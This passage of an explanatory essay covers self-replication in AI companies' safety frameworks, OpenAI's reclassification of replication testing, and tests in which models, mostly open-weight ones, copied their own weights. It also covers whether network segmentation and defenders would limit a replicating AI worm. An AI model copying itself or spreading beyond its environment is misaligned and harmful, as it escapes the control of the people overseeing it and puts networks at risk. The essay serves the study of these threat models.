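AI companies publish frameworks specifying which model abilities would require stronger safeguards or delay a release. Replication used to be prominent in them. Pan and colleagues quote an OpenAI framework that listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, and describe similar concerns at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

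In a May 2026 account, Air and colleagues write that past versions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks tracked replication. They report that version 2 of OpenAI's framework moved replication from the tracked categories to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released. OpenAI may have revised the framework since then.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A replication score without information about network boundaries, defenders or the model's propensity to replicate is a weak basis for holding back a product. The hacking skills a replicating agent would need are dangerous whether or not it copies itself, and a company can test for them directly.

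The drawback is that nobody has to act when the score rises. GPT-5 never produced a copy in Palisade's tests, while GPT-5.4 produced one in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. Under the framework as Air and colleagues describe it, an increase like that would not by itself delay a release. A test in a research category can still give early warning, but only if someone has decided how to respond.

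Company thresholds also have limited reach. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over it after publishing the weights. A framework at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't affect what Zhipu or Alibaba releases, and most of the models that have copied their own weights in these tests were open-weight models from other companies.

### The missing comparison

None of these evaluations tests the same agent on both a flat network and a segmented one, with and without defenders. The AI Security Institute has named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research. It describes the ControlArena project, which simulates an AI laboratory with realistic security measures, as a first step.

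The comparison matters because the two main views of segmentation predict different results. If Guan and colleagues are right that basic segmentation would substantially limit their worm, the segmented network should have far fewer copies than the flat one, even after a long time. If boundaries only delay the spread, the segmented network should reach about the same number of copies, but later. And if delay is valuable mainly because it gives people time to respond, segmentation should make a much bigger difference with defenders than without them. The existing scores are compatible with all three predictions.
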